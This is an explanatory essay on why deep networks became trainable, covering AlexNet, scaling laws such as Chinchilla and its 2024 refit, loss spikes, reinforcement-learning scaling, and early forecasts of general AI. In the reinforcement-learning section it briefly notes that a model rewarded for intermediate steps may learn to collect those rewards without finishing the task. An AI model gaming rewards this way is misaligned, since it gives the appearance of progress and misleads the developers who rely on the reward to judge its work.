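An ordinary processor of 2010 ran at about a fortieth of the graphics card's speed, so the record run would have taken it about six months. Cireşan and colleagues put the processors of the late 1990s at no more than a twentieth of the speed of those of 2010, so the same run would then have taken at least ten years. But their networks got below 1 percent error in under two hours, and reaching that point would have taken about two months in the late 1990s. A patient group could have done that, but its network would have been only about as good as LeNet-5 and no better than a support vector machine. Both were much quicker to train, so the result probably wouldn't have impressed anyone.

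### ImageNet and AlexNet

MNIST digits are small and simple, so a network can learn to recognize them well from 60,000 examples. Photographs of real objects vary far more, and the collections available in the early 2000s were small. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Fei-Fei Li had built one of the better ones as a graduate student, with 9,000 images in 101 categories. In 2007, at Princeton, she began ImageNet, which aimed to cover every common kind of object.

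Li's team found candidate pictures with image search engines and needed people to check them. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that hiring undergraduates for this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks that had opened a couple of years earlier, cut the time to two years. The finished collection had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. So collecting the data, too, had to wait for technology, in this case a web full of photographs and a cheap way to hire people to label them. The project also depended on an idea that most of Li's colleagues doubted, that their algorithms would benefit from so many images.

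For two years they seemed to be right. Li's team ran an annual competition on a subset with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. More data alone evidently did not produce a large improvement with the methods most people were using.

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues entered AlexNet, a convolutional network of the type LeCun had developed in 1989, in the ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and 60 million adjustable numbers, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Krizhevsky split the network across two GPUs because it was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. The 1.2 million training images were too few for a network of this size, so the team added cropped and mirrored versions of them. It also used dropout, which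 switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to keep the other units from depending on them.

The competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error by that measure was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Some accounts instead give 16.4 percent, which the team also reported and got by averaging five networks trained only on the competition's images. For 15.3 percent it added two networks first trained on the full ImageNet collection. The fair comparison with the runner-up is probably 16.4 percent, which still leaves a margin of almost ten percentage points. A single network had an error of 18.2 percent, so averaging does not explain the win.

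Since everyone in the competition had the same training images, the margin must come from the method and the computing power behind it. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured a few parts of the method separately:

- A network with half as many units in each convolutional layer, small enough for one GPU, had an error 1.2 points higher.
- Removing a step that rescales neighboring units' outputs cost another 1.2 points.
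- A simpler way of summarizing neighboring outputs between layers cost 0.3 points.

These effects are small next to the ten-point margin. The parts that probably mattered most are missing from the list because the team could not have trained the same network without them. Without the enlarged training data, overfitting would have forced the team to use a much smaller network, and with tanh units or ordinary processors, training would have taken too long. AlexNet is good evidence that the combination worked but much weaker evidence about which ingredient had been missing. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster GPUs and bigger data sets to be enough to improve their results further.

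### LeCun's 1989 network, retrained in 2022

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, came closer to separating method from data. For a 2022 blog post, he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader and changed it step by step. The original images were no longer available, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same 16 by 16 pixels. Training had taken LeCun three days, but it took Karpathy about 90 seconds on a laptop's CPU, roughly 3,000 times faster.

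Karpathy then applied what researchers had learned in the 33 years since. He replaced the squared error with a measure better suited to choosing among categories, switched to a variant of the Adam optimizer, shifted the training images by up to a pixel, and added dropout and ReLUs. The network's layout and size stayed the same. In a separate test he kept the 1989 method and trained on about seven times as many digits. The approximate errors on new digits were as follows.

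| Training digits | 1989 method | Later methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 50,000 | 2.7% | 1.25% |

New methods alone cut the errors by about 60 percent, and more data alone cut them by about a third. Each helped less when the other was already in place. Most of the methods in the right-hand column limit overfitting or make better use of each example, so they partly substitute for extra data. ReLUs alone made little difference, as expected in a network with only three hidden layers.

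Both improvements required more computation. The later methods needed about 80 passes through the training digits instead of 23, which would have lengthened LeCun's three-day run to ten days or more. The run with more data used 100 passes through seven times as many images, or about 30 times as much computation as the original. In 1989 it would have occupied the workstation for three months, so LeCun could hardly have used 50,000 labeled digits even if someone had offered them to him.

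### "Obvious" insights that took decades

The experiments show how much each ingredient helped once people had it. They don't explain why the ideas took so long, and this is the main point of disagreement among people who have drawn lessons for the future.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the ideas were hard to find. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists three tricks: making the starting weights smaller, replacing the sigmoid with the ReLU, and taking larger steps when small gradients keep pointing the same way. A programmer can grasp each in a minute, but by their account the field went without them for decades.

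Yudkowsky and Soares infer that we can't rely on researchers to find a simple solution even within two years of its becoming important. They expect that building AI safely will also take many insights, some of which will look obvious afterwards. They argue that decades of trial and error are too dangerous if a mistake along the way could kill everyone. If developers reply that they have no other way to find the answers, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that someone should shut those developers down.

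They date the ideas too late, placing the trick for starting weights about six decades after 1943 and crediting the third trick to Hinton in 2012. LeCun was already scaling his starting weights in 1989. ReLUs and momentum both date from the 1960s, and momentum has much the same effect as the third trick. Somebody had each idea long before the field adopted it, so the slow part was recognizing which of many ideas worked. This doesn't much weaken their conclusion, because a solution nobody recognizes is no more useful than one nobody has thought of, but it raises the question of what recognition depends on.

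### Cheap computing first

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter, the pseudonymous essayist gwern argues that progress depended on failed experiments, and therefore on the price of computing. He thinks researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers of earlier decades. But they could find those techniques only by running many prototypes that failed, and no one would pay for the supercomputer time. The search had to wait until computing was so cheap that people with almost no funding could afford to fail repeatedly.

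Gwern adds that competition made the trap worse. A very general method has to learn everything from data, so while data and computers are small, it does worse than a rival method with human knowledge built in. The rival gets the funding, and the general method looks useless for another decade. People who appeal to faster future computers sound like wishful thinkers, and they cannot prove otherwise until those computers exist. By then the hardware is so far ahead of what the neglected method needs that a single GPU is enough to set records.

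He concludes from this that neural networks could not have succeeded in the 1970s. He expects that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s or convolutional networks in the 1970s would have changed little. As evidence, he notes that a version of residual connections appeared in the 1980s and had no effect.

The digit experiments fit his account fairly well. In the late 1990s, a plain deep network would have needed months of computing just to match its rivals, and years to clearly beat them. The pace of progress after 2006 also fits. That year Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that made GPUs easy to program, and most of the remedies described in the previous section followed between 2010 and 2015.

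But some of the missing ideas needed hardly any computing. Glorot and Bengio's rule follows from adding up variances on paper, and Hochreiter worked out the vanishing gradient in a diploma thesis. Both ideas might have come years earlier if more people had been interested in the question. Gwern would presumably say that people weren't interested because there were no results. That may be true, but it makes his claim about alternate histories very hard to test.

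The two readings imply different speeds for future research. If insight is simply slow, more computers will not help much. If the bottleneck was how long failed experiments took, solutions should come faster now, because a run that once took three days on a workstation takes a minute and a half on a laptop. That is less reassuring about the danger Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because faster failures speed up a search only where people can survive them, and gwern's account makes trial and error even more essential to discovery than theirs does.

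### The hardware lottery

Gwern treats computing power as a single quantity that gets cheaper. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that the kind of computer also matters. In her terms, a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks.

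Ordinary processors carry out varied instructions one after another and must fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which soon overloads this channel. A few companies and laboratories built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of those that came into use were designed for the logic programs of symbolic AI. The dominant programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, also favored symbolic methods. Some chips were made for neural networks, but they had too few buyers to survive. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on GPUs, which had been developed for video games. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project needed 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, while a project a year later did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

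She goes too far when she writes that it simply was not possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, since LeCun did so in 1989. Cireşan and colleagues got a 40-fold speedup from their GPU, and they estimated that computing power per euro grew between 100 and 1,000 times per decade. At that rate, ordinary processors would have caught up in five to eight years. By this rough estimate, GPUs built for video games probably brought the breakthrough forward by less than a decade, assuming that ordinary processors would have kept up that pace.

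Hooker's warning applies to current research too. Capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, so few people can afford to test them at scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. As manufacturers tailor chips to transformers, rivals such as text diffusion may lose out for lack of suitable hardware, even if they would be better in the long run. Hooker admits that such claims are hard to prove, because nobody can observe how research would have gone with different chips.

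### An idea whose value grows with the computer

Researchers can, however, compare an old method with its successor using different amounts of computing. The transformer replaced the LSTM as the standard design for language after 2017. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both on web text. For several levels of accuracy, they asked how many times more arithmetic operations (FLOP) the LSTM needed than the transformer to predict text equally well.

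According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A 2026 revision of the study changed these figures to 7.9 and 29, but the transformer's advantage still grew with the amount of computation.

The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the formula

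avoidable error = A × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute and A a constant. The avoidable error is what remains after subtracting the part that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks tiny, but to halve its avoidable error the transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute, and the LSTM about 31,000 times. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

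Extrapolated to less compute, the same formulas imply that the advantage disappears at around 10¹³ FLOP. A computer performing ten million operations a second, a good speed for a workstation around 1990, would take twelve days to do that much. If the fit holds that far down, a researcher who had invented the transformer in 1990 would have seen no reason to prefer it. This is the kind of trap gwern describes, although it involves a different method and an extrapolation well below the range the researchers fitted.

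Extrapolating upwards is at least as risky, and the study's wider claims depend on it. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train recent large models. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this extrapolation heroic. They originally estimated that better algorithms had made training 6,930 times more efficient by 2023, mostly because of the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. In the revision, their central estimate is 3,360. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding fixed the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

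The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because few people have studied how to scale them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated the transformer's advantage at 7.2 times, with a 95 percent range from 3.3 to 45.7, using the results of published models instead of new experiments. It gives one figure for all sizes, so it cannot show whether the advantage grows with size.

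### How far the causes can be separated

Credit for an advance often cannot be divided into shares for ideas, chips and data, because the advance needed more than one of them. If AlexNet would have failed without GPUs and also without ImageNet, each deserves credit for the whole success, and the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem when they put four older components back into a modern transformer. They first tested the components one at a time, and multiplying the four efficiency losses together suggested that the newer components had made training 3.4 times more efficient. When they put back all four at once, efficiency fell only 1.3-fold. They compare this to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. An experiment that changes a single factor can exaggerate that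 factor's importance, because the rest of the system is adapted to the newer version.

Experiments can measure how many times more computing would make up for the lack of an idea in a particular network at a particular size. The factor was about six for ReLUs in a four-layer network, and between 6 and 26 for the transformer in the range covered by experiments. There may be no such factor for suitable starting weights in He's 30-layer network, because the network did not learn at all with the older weights. Only this last case fits the definition of a blocking problem, and even then, using a 22-layer network would have avoided it.

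For the networks people wanted to use before 2006, a lack of computing power and data was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas, because LeCun's methods already worked at the sizes his computers could handle. Training much deeper networks required new ideas. Cheap computing probably also explains much of why those ideas caught on when they did, but this is a judgement about what people would have done with other machines, and the evidence for it is far weaker than the evidence from the experiments.

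## How did training become predictable, and where does it still fail?

Once researchers could count on large networks to train, they wanted to know, in the words of *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), "by how much will error change with model scaling?" The answer was worth a lot of money because a developer who can forecast the result of a large training run from small ones doesn't have to pay for the large run to find out.

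### The first scaling laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks at Baidu on larger and larger portions of the same data. They covered translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of GPU time. With very little data the networks mostly guessed. Beyond that point the error followed a power law,

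error = a × m^(−b),

where m is the number of training examples and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Theory usually gave b as 0.5 or 1, but the measured values lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation b was about 0.128, so halving the error takes roughly 225 times as much data, whereas an exponent of 0.5 would make it four times.

In these experiments, better designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent. However, Gundlach found different exponents for training compute when comparing the LSTM with the transformer, as described in the previous section.

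At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did the same for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1.

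The loss fell smoothly as the models, the data and the training compute grew, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the number of parameters (the weights and biases) cut the loss by about 5 percent. The shape of the network, including its depth, had come to matter little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

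Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters.

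### The Chinchilla formula

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually until the end of a run. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all its runs, which made short runs look worse than they were, because the loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point.

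Hoffmann's group summarized its results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the model's final loss.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have.
- N is the number of parameters. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants. The exponents α and β set how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks.

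The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens,

A/N^α = 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 406.4/4,868 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 410.7/2,517 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

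Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and a training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. The example therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher needed roughly as much, but the formula gives it a higher loss, 1.99, because its larger size lowers the loss by only 0.03 while its smaller amount of text raises it by 0.09.

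DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann's group trained one model with 4.7 billion parameters, the size Kaplan's formula recommended, and another with 2.8 billion, about the size the group's own formula recommended. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

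### The 2024 correction

The formula also tells a developer how to divide a fixed budget. Making the model 1 percent larger then means using about 1 percent less text. The first change lowers the size term by α percent of its value, and the second raises the data term by β percent of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Chinchilla fails this test with the published constants. The left side is 0.34 × 0.083 ≈ 0.028 and the right side is 0.28 × 0.163 ≈ 0.046, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. But Hoffmann's group also estimated the best split in two other ways, and both supported Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

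Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart in which each dot's position showed a model's size and compute and its color showed the loss. They recovered data from 245 runs, set aside five outliers and refitted the formula.

| | Published fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
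| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |
| Loss for 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The published constants had two faults. Hoffmann's group had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the program that fitted the constants averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The group confirmed this. The same fault made the group's estimates look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

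The practical advice to increase parameters and tokens together held up. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of text, and got 70.0 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens as the best use of Gopher's training compute. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later reanalyzed the original chart with a more exact method, and supports both the advice and the wider margin of error.

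The formula is less reliable for estimating how much room for improvement remains. The published fit and the re-fit nearly agree on Chinchilla's loss, but the published fit puts the avoidable part at 0.25 and the re-fit at only 0.16. A formula can fit existing models well and still give a poor estimate of how far the loss can fall.

Developers now often depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model. A smaller model trained on much more text may cost more to train to the same loss but still save money overall if people use it heavily.

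### How far ahead the laws can see

The best test of a scaling law is to predict the loss of a model that has not yet been trained. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes such a test with models of particle physics data. The researchers fitted a law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and then trained five more models. All five losses came within 0.7 percent of the predictions.

Results for language models are more mixed. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits a power law to the recovered Chinchilla runs for models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the loss of the larger ones with an average error of 1.34 percent. A curved formula cuts this to 0.79 percent. These errors are small, but important differences between models can be just as small. At a loss of 2, an error of 1.34 percent is 0.027, about as large as the gap the re-fitted formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

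Errors also grow as forecasts extend further beyond known runs, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains why. If a developer's estimate of the exponent is off by 0.01, a forecast for ten times the compute gets the avoidable loss wrong by about 2 percent, and a forecast for a thousand times the compute by about 7 percent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports this kind of decline for the Chinchilla formula, which fits known runs well but forecasts new ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

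Predictions can also fail when the data changes as models grow. In *InfoLaw* (2026), a standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters overestimated how well models of up to 7 billion would perform when the text varied in quality and some of it was repeated. This matters for developers running short of good new text.

Some of the disappointment with small experiments comes from careless tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 combinations, but one was clear though imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters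 to 28.1 percent at 134 million. The results are encouraging for laboratories with small budgets, although the largest model tested had only 268 million parameters and the researchers warn that small errors still compound in long forecasts.

According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why a language model's loss follows a power law. Without an accepted theory, developers trust scaling laws because they have worked, and have less reason to trust them far outside the range where they have been tested.

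### Predictable loss, less predictable abilities

The average loss is a crude measure of what a model can do. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, its average loss falls by only about 0.003, which is easy to overlook. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting abilities to this averaging. The researchers trained a network to forecast results on 66 tasks from the losses on individual tokens, and its errors were 44 percent smaller than those of the usual formulas.

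The way a task is scored can also turn steady progress into a jump. If a problem has ten steps and the model must get every one right, raising its accuracy per step from 80 to 95 percent raises its success rate from 11 to 60 percent.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. However, the 2026 study of small models cites evidence that, among models trained on the same data, those with equal loss have much the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer can then use the loss to compare two designs, but still can't tell beforehand which abilities a lower loss will bring.

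### Loss spikes

A scaling law forecasts the loss of a training run that goes well. In a large run, the loss may fall steadily for weeks and then shoot up within a few steps, which engineers call a loss spike. Often the loss comes back down by itself, but sometimes the team has to intervene.

In 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times while Google's engineers were training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, even though they capped the size of the gradient. Each time, they resumed training from a copy of the weights saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of text. The spikes came from the combination of those batches with a particular state of the weights, not from bad text alone, as the engineers had first suspected. When they fed the same batches to a copy of the model from a different point in training, there was no spike.

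Restarting wastes computing time and doesn't fix the cause. Two more recent remedies address specific causes, both involving signals that grow too large.

The first comes from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Moonshot used an optimizer called Muon, which evens out each update so that the weights don't move mainly in a few dominant directions. Models learned more from each token with Muon than with the usual optimizer, but their attention scores tended to grow extremely large. A transformer uses these scores to decide how much each token should draw on the others. It computes each score by multiplying a "query" from one token by a "key" from another, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If two scores differ by 2, the shares are 88 and 12 percent. If they differ by 20, the second share is about two billionths, and almost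 no gradient gets through, much as in a sigmoid unit stuck at the flat end of its curve.

Each score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights behind both quadruples it. Moonshot's remedy checks the largest score after each update. If that score exceeds 100, the optimizer shrinks both sets of weights. If it is 400, for example, the optimizer halves each set, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens, but it published no run of the same size without the remedy, so the comparison with and without it comes from smaller models.

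The other remedy, from the Chinese company DeepSeek around the turn of 2026, fixes a problem with a modified residual connection. Researchers at ByteDance had widened the path around each layer into several parallel streams, and the model learned during training how to mix them between layers. The mixing improved the models, but the signal was no longer guaranteed to pass through at its original size.

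If two streams have values 3 and 1, and each new stream is its old value plus 0.2 times the other, they become 3.2 and 1.6, and their sum grows from 4 to 4.8. Sixty such layers multiply the sum by more than 50,000. DeepSeek's version, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 both into and out of each stream. If each new stream is 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the other, the streams become 2.8 and 1.2, and the sum stays at 4 through any number of layers. In DeepSeek's tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, the loss surged partway through training in the unconstrained version but not in the constrained one.

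Training can still fail for the same reason it did in the 1990s. A signal passing through a network is multiplied by a factor at each layer, and over many layers the product can shrink toward zero or grow out of control. Engineers now know where to look for this problem, but each new design can bring it back, sometimes only in networks so large that they are too expensive to test routinely.

### One reward for thousands of steps

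After pre-training a language model, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the result with a number called the reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

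In their own experiments on math problems, one step of training works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the 16.
4. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

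If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. An answer can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and every token in it gets the same advantage. If the model reasons well for ten pages and then drops a minus sign, training discourages the good reasoning as well as the mistake.

Finding out which token caused a failure is an example of the credit-assignment problem that Minsky described in 1961. Backpropagation can't do it here, because it can't work backwards through the checking program or through a website or computer that the model operated. The only way to find the token is to compare many attempts.

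The comparison gets harder as tasks get longer. Suppose the reward is the sum of independent, equally variable contributions from T steps. To measure the effect of one step, training has to average out the noise from the others, which takes a number of attempts proportional to T. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 therefore takes 100 times as many attempts, each 100 times as long, or 10,000 times as much computing. Real training should need less, because the same weights act at every step and what the model learns at one step can help at another.

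Success also becomes rare. A model that gets each of 1,000 necessary steps right 99.5 percent of the time completes the task in only 0.7 percent of attempts. In about nine out of ten groups of 16 attempts, none succeeds. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it, however close some attempts came.

One remedy is to reward intermediate steps, which resembles Minsky's proposal to break tasks into subgoals. But someone then has to decide which steps deserve a reward, and a model may learn to collect those rewards without finishing the task.

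### Does reinforcement learning scale predictably?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They measured the share of answers a model gets right on held-out problems, which can't exceed 1, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

success rate = start + (ceiling − start)/(1 + (midpoint/C)^steepness),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. Take a start of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. The success rate is then 0.53 after 4,000 hours, 0.59 after 8,000 and 0.60 after 16,000.

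They combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. For their longest run, with a model of 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The actual results followed the prediction closely. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000, again accurately.

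These forecasts are good over a short range of compute. As the example shows, an S-shaped curve flattens out, so once a run has passed the steep part, a forecast for twice the compute is unlikely to be far off. Each training recipe also needs its own fitted curve. Different methods had different ceilings, some that looked better early fell behind later, and some became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

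One of the largest improvements in reinforcement learning came from more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, a technical detail like the starting weights of 2010. Reinforcement learning uses one program to generate answers and another to train on them. Because the two round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the updates. The more precise arithmetic reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished recipe, however, removing this fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the other changes had already made training more robust.

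*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the success rate. Both fit the observed runs almost perfectly. But the S-shaped curve implies a ceiling that more compute can't raise, while the simpler law has none until the success rate approaches 1. Most runs stop too early to show which is right. The forecasts were reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable for coding and planning.

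Mathematics is a favorable case because a program can check the answer within seconds and the model works alone. Khatri's group left multi-turn tasks to future work, and in those tasks a single late reward applies to the most steps.

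## How did forecasts of general AI change once deep networks could be trained?

"General AI" usually means a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do, although forecasters define it differently. Researchers began predicting it in the 1950s, when they could not yet train even one hidden layer. Once deep networks became trainable, many people changed their minds about which method would lead to it. But there is little evidence that they also predicted an earlier arrival until 2022 or 2023, when language models drew wide attention.

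### Forecasts while training was blocked

Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". He wrote that it would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the *New York Times* quoted him that year as calling it the first device to think as the human brain does. Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the hostility to his work partly on the press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". An Oklahoma newspaper had announced a Frankenstein monster, but Rosenblatt's own article had made claims that were nearly as strong.

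People who didn't work on neural networks were just as hopeful. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would start designing better machines and set off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier guess.

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of such predictions for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. For example, a 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article is unreliable, with errors such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

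Some researchers were cautious all along. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two. He identified a shortage of computing power, since the simulations had a few thousand cells at most. He also identified the lack of a training method, writing that even with ten billion cells, nobody would know how to connect them.

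The earliest known survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said longer. The median estimate, between 1992 and 2022, was not wildly optimistic. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for narrow commercial tasks.

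He warned against drawing strong conclusions from this record. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. That sample is too narrow to support the common claim that AI forecasts are always too early.

### The case from hardware

The collection contained only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. Two were by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had been John McCarthy's student at Stanford. McCarthy believed existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, but Moravec had watched the laboratory's computer struggle with simple vision programs and thought it was far too slow.

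Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the speed required as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
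4. If computing kept getting cheaper at the current rate, a machine that fast would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

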